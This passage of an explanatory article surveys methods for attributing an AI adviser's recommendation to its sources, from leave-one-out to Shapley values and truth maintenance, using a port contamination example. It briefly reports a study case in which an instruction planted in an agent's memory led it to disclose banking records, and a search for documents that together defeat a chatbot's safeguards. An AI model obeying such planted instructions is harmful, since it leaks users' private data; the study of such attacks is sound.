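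Together these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so scoring the sources takes about a thirtieth as long as writing the answer. However, the small model may depend on different sources from the large one. A correlation of 0.94 across thousands of sentences is reassuring about the typical sentence, but the result could still be wrong for the one document an official is worried about.

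#### Learning from attention

When a model writes a token, components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the model takes from it. Averaging these weights across all heads measures influence reasonably well for some models and badly for others, because the heads do different jobs.

AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced, learns which heads to trust. It gives each head h a coefficient θ_h and scores source i by adding up the attention that the source receives:

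score_i = θ₁a₁ᵢ + θ₂a₂ᵢ + … + θ_H a_Hᵢ

where a_hᵢ is the attention that head h gives to source i, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, made 32 random removals in each, and chose the values that best predicted the effects.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring the sources of a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less computation in total than making 32 fresh removals for each answer. It was about as accurate as methods that make many removals for every answer, and it worked nearly as well when trained on a general collection of examples as on examples from the task itself. The three models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

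*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for System One models, which are language models adapted to choose from a fixed list of options without writing any text. Such a model gives probabilities for "hold" and "release" in one pass, so a tester can see at once whether removing a source reverses the recommendation. The method learns to predict leave-one-out scores from attention, using about 45,000 training questions. It adds only 2–7% to the time the model takes to decide. On models built from Google's Gemma, leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as Jevidence.

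Cheng and colleagues judged the methods by how often the top-ranked passage was one that people had marked as evidence for the correct answer. These are the results for one model on 3,279 questions:

| Method | Top passage matches human-marked evidence |
|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3% |
| ContextCite, 128 removals | 86.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4% |
| AT2 | 54.9% |

Jevidence was trained to predict leave-one-out scores but performed better than they did, which is possible only because the test measures something other than those scores. Cheng and colleagues say they want to find passages relevant to the question, whether or not those passages influenced the model. The two methods performed almost equally well on questions where removing a single marked passage clearly changed the model's answer probability. Jevidence's lead came mainly from the other questions, such as those where several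 passages contained the same evidence or where the model didn't need the document.

In another test, Cheng and colleagues put a wrong answer into the question and asked the model whether it was correct. Leave-one-out then identified the human-marked evidence much less often, while Jevidence identified it about as often as before. That makes Jevidence better for showing people what to read. But a source-sensitivity report should identify whatever influenced the advice, including a passage the adviser misread.

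#### A method with a guarantee

None of these shortcuts comes with a proof that its estimates are close to the true leave-one-out values. In November 2026, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues) gave such a proof for models that satisfy a condition called stability.

Their method allows a source to be partly removed. Each source has a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves it in place and 1 hides it completely. The log-probability of the answer then varies smoothly with the weights, and a Taylor series can describe it. The first-degree terms contain one weight each. The second-degree terms contain products of two weights, including the square of a single weight, and so on. Stability means that the higher-degree terms shrink fast enough. If T_r stands for all the coefficients of degree r, then for every positive number B,

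‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

where ‖T_r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and α(B) doesn't grow with the number of sources. Roughly, complicated interactions among many sources have to be weak.

The algorithm finds the first-degree terms exactly with backpropagation, the technique used to train neural networks. It estimates the higher-degree terms by changing all the weights together in random directions and combining the results. A few sources will still have unreliable estimates, so the algorithm removes those one at a time and measures the effect directly.

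For a small error ε, the number of evaluations is at most proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations needed, which doesn't depend on the number of sources. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor, unless there are so few sources that removing each one in turn takes fewer.

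With an error of 0.01, the expression is about 215, before multiplying by a constant that could be large. Each evaluation also involves derivatives, so it is slower than an ordinary forward pass. The official with 40 sources would do better with 41 passes, so the result matters mainly for contexts with many thousands of tokens or sentences. Liaw and colleagues tested it only on a model with 1 billion parameters and 12 short paragraphs, and they call their experiments "extremely minimal". In that test the terms shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires. It is not yet known whether they also shrink in large models whose sources interact strongly.

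#### What a closed model allows

Many of these methods require access to the model's internals. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, which doesn't give customers the model's attention weights or gradients (the derivatives that backpropagation calculates). Services differ in whether they will calculate the probability of an answer that the customer supplies.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Access needed |
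|---|---|---|
| Rerunning and comparing recommendations | 820 runs for 40 sources, at 20 runs each | The adviser's answers |
| Leave-one-out on probabilities | One pass per source | The probability of a fixed answer |
| ContextCite | 32 passes or more | The probability of a fixed answer |
| AttriBoT | Up to 300 times less than leave-one-out | The same, plus stored intermediate results or a smaller related model |
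| AT2 | Less than one pass, after training | Attention weights, or the internal states needed to calculate them |
| Jevidence | 2–7% more time, after training | Attention weights |
| Sketching | Independent of the number of sources | Gradients |

An outsider testing a closed adviser can always use the slowest method, which is also the one that measures recommendations directly. The developer has full access and could use any of the methods, so a port that buys an adviser could ask the developer for the scores.

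### Advisers that search for themselves

All these methods assume that the adviser has all its sources before it starts. Many advisers are now agents, which search for documents, read them and decide what to look for next. A source that an agent reads early can affect which others it finds.

Suppose the port's adviser reads news report B, which mentions that the exporter recalled some of its goods last year. It then searches for the recall and finds two official notices, D and E. If a tester deletes B from the final set of documents and asks for a new recommendation, the adviser still has D and E, so B seems unimportant. But if the tester blocks B and reruns the whole investigation, the adviser may never search for the recall and may recommend releasing the shipment.

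Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting B at the end shows whether the other documents support the advice. Rerunning the investigation without B shows whether the adviser would still have given the same advice. The first result is more useful to an official who learns that B got its facts wrong, because they can still rely on the official notices. The second matters more if someone may have planted B to steer the investigation.

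Deleting B at the end can also leave traces of it. Agents often write notes as they work, and a summary of B in those notes will remain unless the tester finds and removes it.

A full rerun avoids this but takes more work, because each of the 820 runs becomes a whole investigation. The tester can save some of that work by restarting from the step where the agent first saw the source, since nothing before that step could have depended on it. The results will also be noisier, because two investigations can follow different paths even with the same sources available. If the agent uses the live web, pages may change between runs, so the tester should save copies.

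Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested the approach that takes less computation on 1,349 agent records. Each record lists the steps an agent took, such as reading an instruction or using a tool, and ends with an action to explain. In one, an instruction stored in the agent's memory led it to disclose banking records several steps later. Language models helped label the main cause of each action. Chen and colleagues then deleted each earlier step in turn and, without rerunning the steps in between, calculated how much less probable the final action became.

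Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of cases. Its success depended heavily on how far back the cause was:

| Action to explain | Cause immediately before the action | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 100% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 94.6% | 44.6% |

The 100% isn't impressive, because in those cases there were usually only two earlier steps to choose from. Across all three kinds of action, the method succeeded about 92% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action and about 30% of the time when it came earlier. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps in between, which are competing explanations for the action. We would expect this if the early cause works through later steps. Deleting the instruction in memory leaves the tool results it led to, and those may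 be enough to make the disclosure probable. Some of the failures may not be errors, though, since an action can have more than one reasonable explanation and the labels allow only one main cause.

Research systems with several agents add another difficulty, because information passes from agent to agent before it reaches the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three such systems, in which some agents search the web and summarise what they find, and a main agent, the orchestrator, writes a report with citations. For each sentence with a faulty citation, they checked whether the orchestrator had represented its input correctly. If it had, they checked the agent that supplied that input, and kept working backwards until they found where the error began. Their automated check matched the judgments of human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

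In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that writes the report. The agents that wrote research notes made mistakes more often, in 71% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues sampled, against 31% for the orchestrator, but many sentences in those notes never reach the final report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were problems with citations, such as leaving out a source it had used, and the rest were claims that its input didn't support.

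Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original web pages instead of the research notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 65% to 70%, without noticeably changing the reports' overall quality.

Their method tests for support, not influence, but the errors it found make a finished report's citations a poor guide to which sources a tester should remove. Research systems sometimes invent web addresses, so Hirsch and colleagues took their list of sources from the log of pages each system had retrieved. A tester can do the same before deciding what to remove.

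## What does removing one source at a time miss?

Leave-one-out testing removes one source at a time and keeps all the others. If two sources carry the same information, removing either one changes little, because the other still supplies it. The port's two news reports, B and C, may be such a pair. If the journalist behind C rewrote B without doing any new reporting, anyone who has read B learns nothing from C.

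### The shipment with a copied report

The table gives the probability of contamination for every combination of sources, and the recommendation that follows if the port holds shipments above 50%.

| Sources the adviser has | Counting B and C as independent | Counting C as a copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 93%, hold | 82%, hold |
| A with either B or C | 82%, hold | 82%, hold |
| B and C | 69%, hold | 43%, release |
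| A only | 60%, hold | 60%, hold |
| B only, or C only | 43%, release | 43%, release |
| None | 20%, release | 20%, release |

The two calculations differ only when the adviser has both news reports. An adviser that treats the news reports as independent multiplies the odds by 3 for each one, so it still gets 69% without the laboratory report. It can then truthfully tell the official that no single source is decisive.

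The correct odds on the full evidence are 0.25 × 6 × 3 = 4.5, or a probability of 82%. Without the laboratory report they are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or 43%, and the port should release the shipment. The laboratory report is therefore decisive, but the adviser has just told the official that the advice would be the same without it. An official who has heard that the laboratory failed an inspection needs to know that the advice depends on its report.

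The adviser's report is still faithful, because it correctly describes what the adviser would have recommended without each source. But it misleads, because double counting made the advice look robust. Leave-one-out shows how a recommendation changes when a source is removed, but not how it should change. More runs would measure the adviser's mistaken response more precisely, but they wouldn't show that it was mistaken.

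Someone who already knows that C is a copy can use leave-one-out to check whether the adviser wrongly counted it as new evidence. Removing a copy should change nothing, so if the probability falls from 93% to 82% without C, the adviser made that mistake.

Leave-one-out can also fail when the adviser reasons correctly. Suppose the port's threshold is 75% and the adviser knows that C copies B. The probability is 82% with all three sources, and it stays at 82% if either B or C is removed. If both are removed, it falls to 60% and the adviser recommends release. The recommendation depends on the news story that B and C both carry, but leave-one-out misses this because one copy of the story always remains.

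In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in long documents, where a sentence often repeats a number from a chart. They gave each model six pages that contained a fact and at least one copy of it. When the model answered correctly, they covered the place a benchmark had labelled as the answer's source and asked again. Then they covered every copy they knew of.

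| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the labelled place covered | Still correct with every known copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when one copy of the fact was removed but not when all copies were. A tester who removed only one copy would have concluded that these answers didn't depend on the fact. Some answers stayed correct even in the last test because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

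The samples are small, and Yuan and colleagues chose them to contain copies, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is. In a separate sample of questions about long documents, about one in five had a copy outside the labelled source. Human reviewers found copies that the original annotation had missed, which would bring the share closer to a third. Copies were more common in financial reports because they print the same figure in several statements.

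ContextCite removes many passages at random, but it has the same problem with copied facts. When a fact had copies, its labelled passage received about a third of the score it would otherwise have got, because the method split the credit among the copies. Yuan and colleagues point out that even removing every copy can't show which one the model used.

### Sources that overlap only in part

Related sources often aren't exact copies. Suppose C's journalist phoned the same informant as B's and asked some new questions. C then adds something to B, but less than an independent report would. Call the likelihood ratio that C adds x, where x is 1 for a copy and 3 for an independent report. Without the laboratory report, the odds are

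0.25 × 3 × x = 0.75x

and the adviser should recommend release if x is below 1.33. In logarithms, which turn the multiplication of ratios into addition, that is about a quarter of the weight of an independent news report. Whether the laboratory report is decisive therefore depends on how much new reporting a journalist did, which nobody at the port may know.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether language models can weigh partly dependent evidence. They generated thousands of puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that both issued three reports. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source, from 0 (independent) to 1 (copies), and told the models its value, so each puzzle had an exact answer.

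The table shows how many independent reports a source was worth when all three of its reports agreed, and the weight two of the models gave it.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was as accurate as Opus. Haiku, a smaller model, gave three identical copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports, though they were worth only one. GPT-6 Luna stayed close to the starting probability and gave agreeing reports too little weight.

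A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried this by telling models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their root-mean-square error rose from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

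So a blanket rule against double counting can discard real evidence, and a capable model does better if someone tells it how its sources are related. The experiment doesn't show whether models can discover these relationships themselves. In the port example, the hard part is learning that B and C share an informant.

### Removing related sources together

If the official knows which sources are related, the tester can remove them as a group. When B and C are both removed, only the laboratory report is left and the probability becomes 60%. The official can then see what the probability would be if the informant behind both stories turned out to be lying, which removing either story alone doesn't show.

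Removing the pair doesn't correct the double counting, though. An adviser that treats B and C as independent will still report 69% when the tester removes A, because it still counts both copies. The adviser has to treat B and C as one source when it weighs the evidence, not only when someone tests it.

Software can look for groups automatically. Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, built a system called RAGonite that answers questions from a company's internal web pages. To explain an answer, it takes these steps:

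1. Sort the retrieved passages into clusters with similar content.
2. Remove one cluster and have the model answer again.
3. Repeat this several times, because the answers vary at random, and average how similar the new answers are to the original.
4. Subtract the average from 1 to get the cluster's contribution.
5. Convert the contributions of all the clusters into percentages.

The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works with closed models. For 364 questions, Saha Roy and colleagues checked whether the top-scoring passage came from the web page that contained the answer. It did for 79.9% of questions with clustering, 79.1% without it, and 77.2% with a simpler method that picked the passage most similar to the answer. Clustering therefore helped with about three questions. But many passages on the right page would count as correct, so this test could easily miss the benefit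 of handling copies properly.

The percentages are also easy to misread. In one example, RAGonite attributed 67% of an answer to a cluster of three passages, but this doesn't mean that those passages supplied two thirds of the answer. Clusters sometimes received nearly equal shares, and Saha Roy and colleagues thought this might look odd to users, so they added a setting that exaggerates the differences.

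A more basic difficulty is that you can't tell from how similar two sources are whether they share an origin. Two newspapers can tell one informant's story in different words, and two independent laboratories can produce almost identical reports because they fill in the same form. Clustering by content would wrongly separate the newspapers and group the laboratories together.

Yuan and colleagues tried a stricter search. A model wrote down the fact a passage supplied, looked for other passages that might state it, and checked each one. Covering everything it found had 78% of the effect of covering every copy the researchers already knew of. But the search found only about 55% of the pages with copies, and about a third of the pages it flagged had none. It also groups passages that state the same fact even when they have different origins. If two laboratories each measured 40 micrograms of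 toxin, the second measurement would be valuable confirmation, and an adviser that counted the two as one would be too cautious.

### Searching for combinations that matter

When nobody knows which sources are related, a tester can remove them in combinations. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool for this, called RAGE and built around Meta's language model Llama 2. RAGE removes each source alone, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on until the answer changes or it reaches a limit. Among combinations of the same size, it starts with those whose sources seem most relevant. The first combination that changes the answer is therefore one of the smallest that can.

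Suppose a tester applies this search to the adviser that counts B and C as independent. No single removal reverses the recommendation. Removing B and C together leaves 60%, so the adviser still recommends holding, but removing A and C leaves 43%, and the recommendation changes. An official who knows that C copies B can tell that removing A alone should have had the same effect, since C adds nothing to B. The official can therefore see that the advice depends on the laboratory, even though the adviser still double-counts B.

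In one demonstration, Rorseth and colleagues asked a model whether Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer or Rafael Nadal was the best tennis player, and gave it documents that ranked them by different measures. The model chose Federer. RAGE found that every combination of documents that led to this answer included a ranking by match wins. But when RAGE moved that ranking from first place to second, the model chose Djokovic. Testers should therefore be careful with removals, because deleting a document also moves every later one forward.

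Testing combinations of sources takes many more runs than testing single sources. With 40 sources and 20 runs per test, testing the single sources takes 800 runs. Testing all 780 pairs takes 15,600, and testing all 9,880 groups of three takes almost 200,000.

The same group later looked for patterns that hold across all combinations. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), they define two kinds of rule. Under a retention rule, the output always has a certain property when particular sources are present, whatever other sources the model has. Under an omission rule, it always has the property when particular sources are absent. These are the shortest rules for the shipment:

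| | Counting B and C as independent | Counting C as a copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser always holds if it has | A, or both B and C | A |
| The adviser always releases if it lacks | A and B, or A and C | A |

Each set in the top row is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it is enough for the recommendation but would not be if any member were missing. The adviser that double counts seems to have two separate grounds for holding the shipment, the laboratory result and the press coverage. Once it counts the copy correctly, the laboratory result is the only ground left.

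Rorseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a medical chatbot that draws on five documents and gives wrong advice about rehabilitation for long COVID. The shortest rule is that the advice is always wrong when documents 2 and 4 are both present. Leave-one-out would have identified both documents, since removing either one corrects the advice. The rule also shows that the two are harmful only together, and that no other document prevents the harm.

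To find retention rules, Rorseth and colleagues' algorithm starts with all the sources and tries smaller and smaller sets. If a set doesn't produce the property, no set inside it can be the basis of a rule, so the algorithm skips those sets. With ten sources there are 1,024 combinations. In tests, the algorithm needed about 500 model calls to find the retention rules and about 250 to find the omission rules. The number of combinations doubles with each extra source, and Rorseth and colleagues consider ten sources a practical limit.

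When there are more sources, they suggest merging documents into large blocks, discarding the blocks that don't matter and splitting the rest. In their example, a tester uses at most 78 calls to find the two documents out of 50 that together defeat a chatbot's safeguards. This works well if only a few documents matter.

Omission rules can go undetected when a model answers from memory. Rorseth and colleagues tested three commercial models on questions that each needed two particular documents. They told the models to reply "N/A" if the answer wasn't in the documents, but the models often guessed anyway. Many guesses were right, probably because the models had seen the same Wikipedia articles in training. In other cases, a supposedly irrelevant document contained enough information to answer. As a result, the algorithm missed many of the expected omission rules, although nearly all the ones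 it found were correct.

### Sharing out the credit

Another response to overlapping sources is to divide the credit among them. The usual method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to divide a team's winnings fairly. Imagine giving the adviser its sources one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each source changes the result when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of those changes. In symbols, the value for source i is

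φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of sources, v(S) is the result the adviser reaches from a set of sources S, and the sum covers every set that doesn't contain i. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in S arrive before i.

For the shipment, let v be the logarithm of the odds, and suppose the adviser knows that C copies B. The three sources can arrive in six orders. The laboratory report multiplies the odds by 6 in all of them, so its value is log 6 = 1.79. News report B multiplies the odds by 3 in the three orders where it arrives before C, which adds log 3 = 1.10, and adds nothing in the other three. Its average is therefore 0.55, and C's average is the same.

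| Source | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| B | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.55 |

The Shapley values add up to 2.89, which is the whole change from 20% to 82% on this scale. The leave-one-out values add up to only 1.79, and someone who took the zeros to mean the news reports were useless might throw both away.

A Shapley value doesn't show whether removing a source would reverse the recommendation. The laboratory report's value is 1.79 whether the adviser treats C as a copy or as an independent report, but removing the laboratory report reverses the recommendation only if the adviser treats C as a copy. The value measures how far a source moves the odds on average, and doesn't depend on how close the final odds are to the port's threshold.

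Subtracting a source's Shapley value from the final log-odds doesn't give the result without that source either. Suppose the threshold is 75%. Without B, the probability is 82%, because C is still there, so the adviser wouldn't release the shipment. Subtracting B's 0.55 gives 72%, which wrongly suggests that the adviser would release it.

The official might set v to 1 for "hold" and 0 for "release", so that the method divides credit for the recommendation itself. For the adviser that counts B and C as independent, A gets two thirds of the credit and each news report gets one sixth. But removing any one source would still leave the recommendation unchanged.

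Copies also lower each other's scores. If ten websites repeat the story in B, each of the eleven documents that now carry it gets a Shapley value of only 0.10. An official scanning the scores for something suspicious could overlook all eleven, though together they have as much influence as one independent news report, or far more if the adviser double counts.

This division makes more sense when the purpose is payment. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) argue that AI search companies should pay the people whose writing they summarise. If two writers supply the same useful information, it seems fair to split the money between them, whereas leave-one-out would pay neither. The paper compared simpler payment rules with exact Shapley values on summaries of Amazon reviews. Equal payments differed from the Shapley values by more than 150%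 on average, and payments based on relevance to the question differed by more than 30%.

Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of sources, so eight reviews need 255 summaries and 40 sources would need about a trillion. Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the work by clustering similar documents, calculating a value for each cluster and dividing it equally among its documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) instead uses a language model to split the finished answer into key points and judge how well each source supports each point. A formula then turns these judgments into Shapley values. In the paper's tests, this method came closer than leave-one-out to identifying the relevant sources. However, it measures which sources support the answer, so a source that misled the adviser might get no credit.

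*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out less accurate than Shapley values but a reasonable choice on a small computing budget. Leave-one-out also suits a source-sensitivity report because the official can picture losing one source. Shapley values are more useful for identifying which sources with leave-one-out scores near zero deserve a closer look.

### How many sources does an answer need?

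A long list of references can suggest that an answer has broad support when a few documents would have been enough. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called source necessity to detect this. It splits an answer into statements and uses a language model to judge which of the listed sources support each one. It then looks for the smallest set of sources that covers every supported statement. Source necessity is the size of that set divided by the number of sources listed.

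They tested AI search and research products on 303 questions in August 2025. These are the results for the research tools and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search:

| System | Average number of sources listed | Source necessity | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 63.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 33.1% | 53.6% |
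| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 32.8% | 58.9% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 31.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 5.5% | 97.5% |

These products have changed since then, and the figures are rough. The language model's judgments of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also say they used an algorithm for the minimum vertex cover problem, and this algorithm doesn't always find the smallest set of supporting sources.

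A score can be low because several sources repeat each other, as B and C do, or because the sources support nothing in the answer. Perplexity's 5.5% seems to have the second cause, since its sources supported almost none of its relevant statements.

A high score doesn't always mean that an official can safely rely on the answer. If every statement depends on a different source, source necessity is 100%, but an error in any source leaves a statement without support. An answer in which two independent laboratories confirm each finding would be much safer, but would score 50%. The measure also weights every statement equally, so a source can count as necessary because it supports a remark about the ship's history, even if it is irrelevant to whether the port should hold the cargo.

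### Recording dependence as the analysis is built

The methods so far start with a finished answer and work backwards. A system could instead record what each conclusion depends on while reasoning. AI researchers developed this idea as truth maintenance. *PACMI* (2026), which applies it to the memory of AI agents, describes two classic designs. Jon Doyle's 1979 system stores a justification for each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when its justification fails. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance, introduced in 1986, stores the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds. It keeps only the minimal sets, which contain no unnecessary assumptions.

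If an adviser counted B and C as independent, its record for "hold the shipment" would contain two sets, {A} and {B, C}. To find out what happens without A, the system crosses out every set that contains A, without running the adviser again. {B, C} remains, so the recommendation stands. A source is decisive if it appears in every set. If the adviser had recorded that B and C share an informant and weighed them accordingly, the record would contain only {A}, and A, the laboratory report, would be decisive.

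The record also shows which combinations of sources would reverse the recommendation if removed. The recommendation fails once every set has lost at least one member, so removing either A and B or A and C reverses it. Checking a particular combination is quick, but finding the smallest one that would overturn a conclusion can be slow when many sets overlap. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) notes that this kind of problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

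These simple records work best when all the sources support the same advice. Suppose a fourth source, D, is a second laboratory test that found nothing. The set {A} may be enough for "hold" on its own, but not once the adviser has read D. A retention rule avoids this problem because it must remain true whatever else the adviser reads.

*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool of this kind that the team built for intelligence analysts. It uses DIVE, a notation the team created, to store people's and programs' judgments about how reliable each piece of information is. The tool draws a diagram that leads from the original sources, through each processing step, to a conclusion. For every item in the diagram, the tool works out which sets of sources, people, programs and types of operation are enough to support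 that item.

Their example is a fictional exercise about a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*. The conclusion is that the ship was in the United States at some point, and there are three routes to it:

- The ship's transponder broadcast its position.
- An article in *Shipping News International*, an invented publication, placed it there.
- So did an invented Twitter post.

An analyst may distrust the transponder because a ship's crew could falsify the position it reports. Switching off all self-reported data greys out the transponder route, but the article and the post still support the conclusion. The analyst can then also switch off named entity recognition, the software that picks out names such as "Lady Ada" and "USA" from text. The conclusion disappears because both remaining routes depend on that software.

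The second test finds a dependence that a list of sources doesn't show. The article and the post have different authors, but the same program read both, and it could confuse two ships with similar names both times. Similarly, an adviser at the port might read two independent laboratory reports through the same faulty scanner. Removing one document at a time wouldn't reveal the fault, because the scanner isn't one of the documents.

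The tool can also show the effect of doubting a source. When an analyst gives a document a confidence of 0.1, everything that depends on it changes colour. Where several routes meet, the user chooses whether to take the minimum, maximum or average of their confidence values. None of these can make a conclusion more certain than its best route, so they don't count independent confirmation as extra evidence. Friedman and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods could fix this.

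They had not yet tested the tool with users, and name a study of its effect on analysts as an important next step. They also assume that every program records its steps correctly, completely and in suitable detail. They warn that if a program doesn't, the results could become "unusable, or worse, misleading".

That assumption is hard to meet when the program is a language model. A log can show that the port's adviser opened A, B and C, but the model doesn't automatically record which of them led it to recommend holding the shipment. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer this kind of dependence from the messages that several AI agents exchange. A second language model traces each part of the final answer back through the messages, and the method then calculates minimal sufficient sets of agents,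 followed by Shapley values, without rerunning the agents. In a medical task with three agents, it needed 86% fewer model calls than calculating Shapley values by exhaustive reruns, and it ranked the agents similarly.

In more complicated tasks, Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little to the content of the answer but did great damage when they failed. A record of one run can't fully replace a rerun, because it shows how the system reached its answer but not what it would have done otherwise. *Keep Your Receipts* therefore uses both. A model builds a database from documents and, for each entry, lists which sets of evidence are sufficient. The system can then delete some of the evidence and have the same model rebuild the entry to check the list.

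## How does distrusting a source differ from removing it?

Suppose the port official has read the laboratory report but has also heard that the laboratory failed an inspection. That makes the result doubtful, though not worthless.

A leave-one-out test treats a source as absent, but people who distrust a source usually mean something else. They may suspect that it is uninformative, for instance because the laboratory skipped the test and sent a result unrelated to the cargo. They may instead suspect that someone planted it to mislead the port, in which case a report of contamination is a reason to think the cargo is clean. Each suspicion leads to a different probability, and sometimes to a different decision.

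### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose again that news report C copies B and that the port holds shipments above 50%. The probability of contamination is 82% with the laboratory report and 43% without it. To work out the cases in between, the official needs to know how often a positive report turns up. If the laboratory finishes in time for two shipments out of three, the official sees a positive report for 60% of contaminated shipments (two thirds of 90%) and 10% of clean ones (two thirds of 15%), so the likelihood ratio is still 6.

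Let r be the probability that the report is informative, meaning that the laboratory tested this cargo in its usual way. Let q be the probability that an uninformative laboratory would have sent the same report, whatever was in the containers. If H is the hypothesis that the shipment is contaminated and E is the report, the likelihood ratio becomes

[r·P(E|H) + (1 − r)·q] / [r·P(E|not H) + (1 − r)·q]

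The numerator is the probability of seeing this report if the shipment is contaminated, averaged over the two kinds of laboratory. The denominator is the same average for a clean shipment. With q = 0.35 and r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.475 / 0.225 = 2.1. Multiplying this by 0.75, the odds of contamination without the report, gives odds of 1.58, or a probability of 61%.

| What the official believes about the laboratory report | Likelihood ratio | Probability of contamination |
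|---|---|---|
| Certainly informative (r = 1) | 6 | 82% |
| 50% likely to be informative | 2.1 | 61% |
| 20% likely to be informative | 1.33 | 50% |
| Certainly uninformative (r = 0) | 1 | 43% |
| Reverse of the truth | 1/6 | 11% |

So the port should still hold the shipment even if there is a 50% chance that the laboratory report is worthless. A leave-one-out test would have shown only that the report is decisive, and an official with mild doubts about it might have released the cargo.

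The adviser doesn't need to know how far the official trusts the laboratory. It can give the break-even value and let the reader do the rest:

> Hold, unless you think it less than 20% likely that the laboratory report is informative.

Two officials who have heard different things about the laboratory can both use this sentence. The CIA division chief who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator could have compared his doubts with such a number.

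The break-even value depends on q, the probability that an uninformative laboratory would send a positive report. When q is 10%, the port should hold the shipment if the report is at least 7% likely to be informative. When q is 100%, the break-even value rises to 42%. An official therefore needs to consider how likely an uninformative source would be to send the same report.

The question "how likely is the report to be informative?" also has two meanings. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), a paper on designing experiments about belief, distinguishes the share of informative sources in general from their share among sources that gave this particular evidence. The 20% is the first kind of share, because it describes the laboratory before anyone saw its result. The official could instead estimate how likely this report is to have come from a real test, now that it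 has arrived. The probability of contamination is then a weighted average of 82% and 43%, with that estimate as the weight on 82%, and it reaches 50% when the estimate is 18%. This second break-even value doesn't depend on q, but the official has to take q into account when making the estimate.

The last row of the table describes a planted report. Suppose a rival exporter forges positive results to delay competitors, and the forgeries turn up for 60% of clean shipments and 10% of contaminated ones. A forged positive then lowers the odds of contamination from 0.75 to 0.75 / 6 = 0.125, which lowers the probability from 43% to 11%. The port should release the shipment at either probability, but at 43% a second test may be worth paying for.

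An official may suspect both carelessness and forgery. If m is the probability that the report is planted, the port breaks even when r − m = 0.2. Someone who thinks the report 50% likely to be informative should therefore still hold the shipment unless they think it more than 30% likely to be planted. (The rule is this simple only because 0.35 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.6.)

### Other models of unreliable sources

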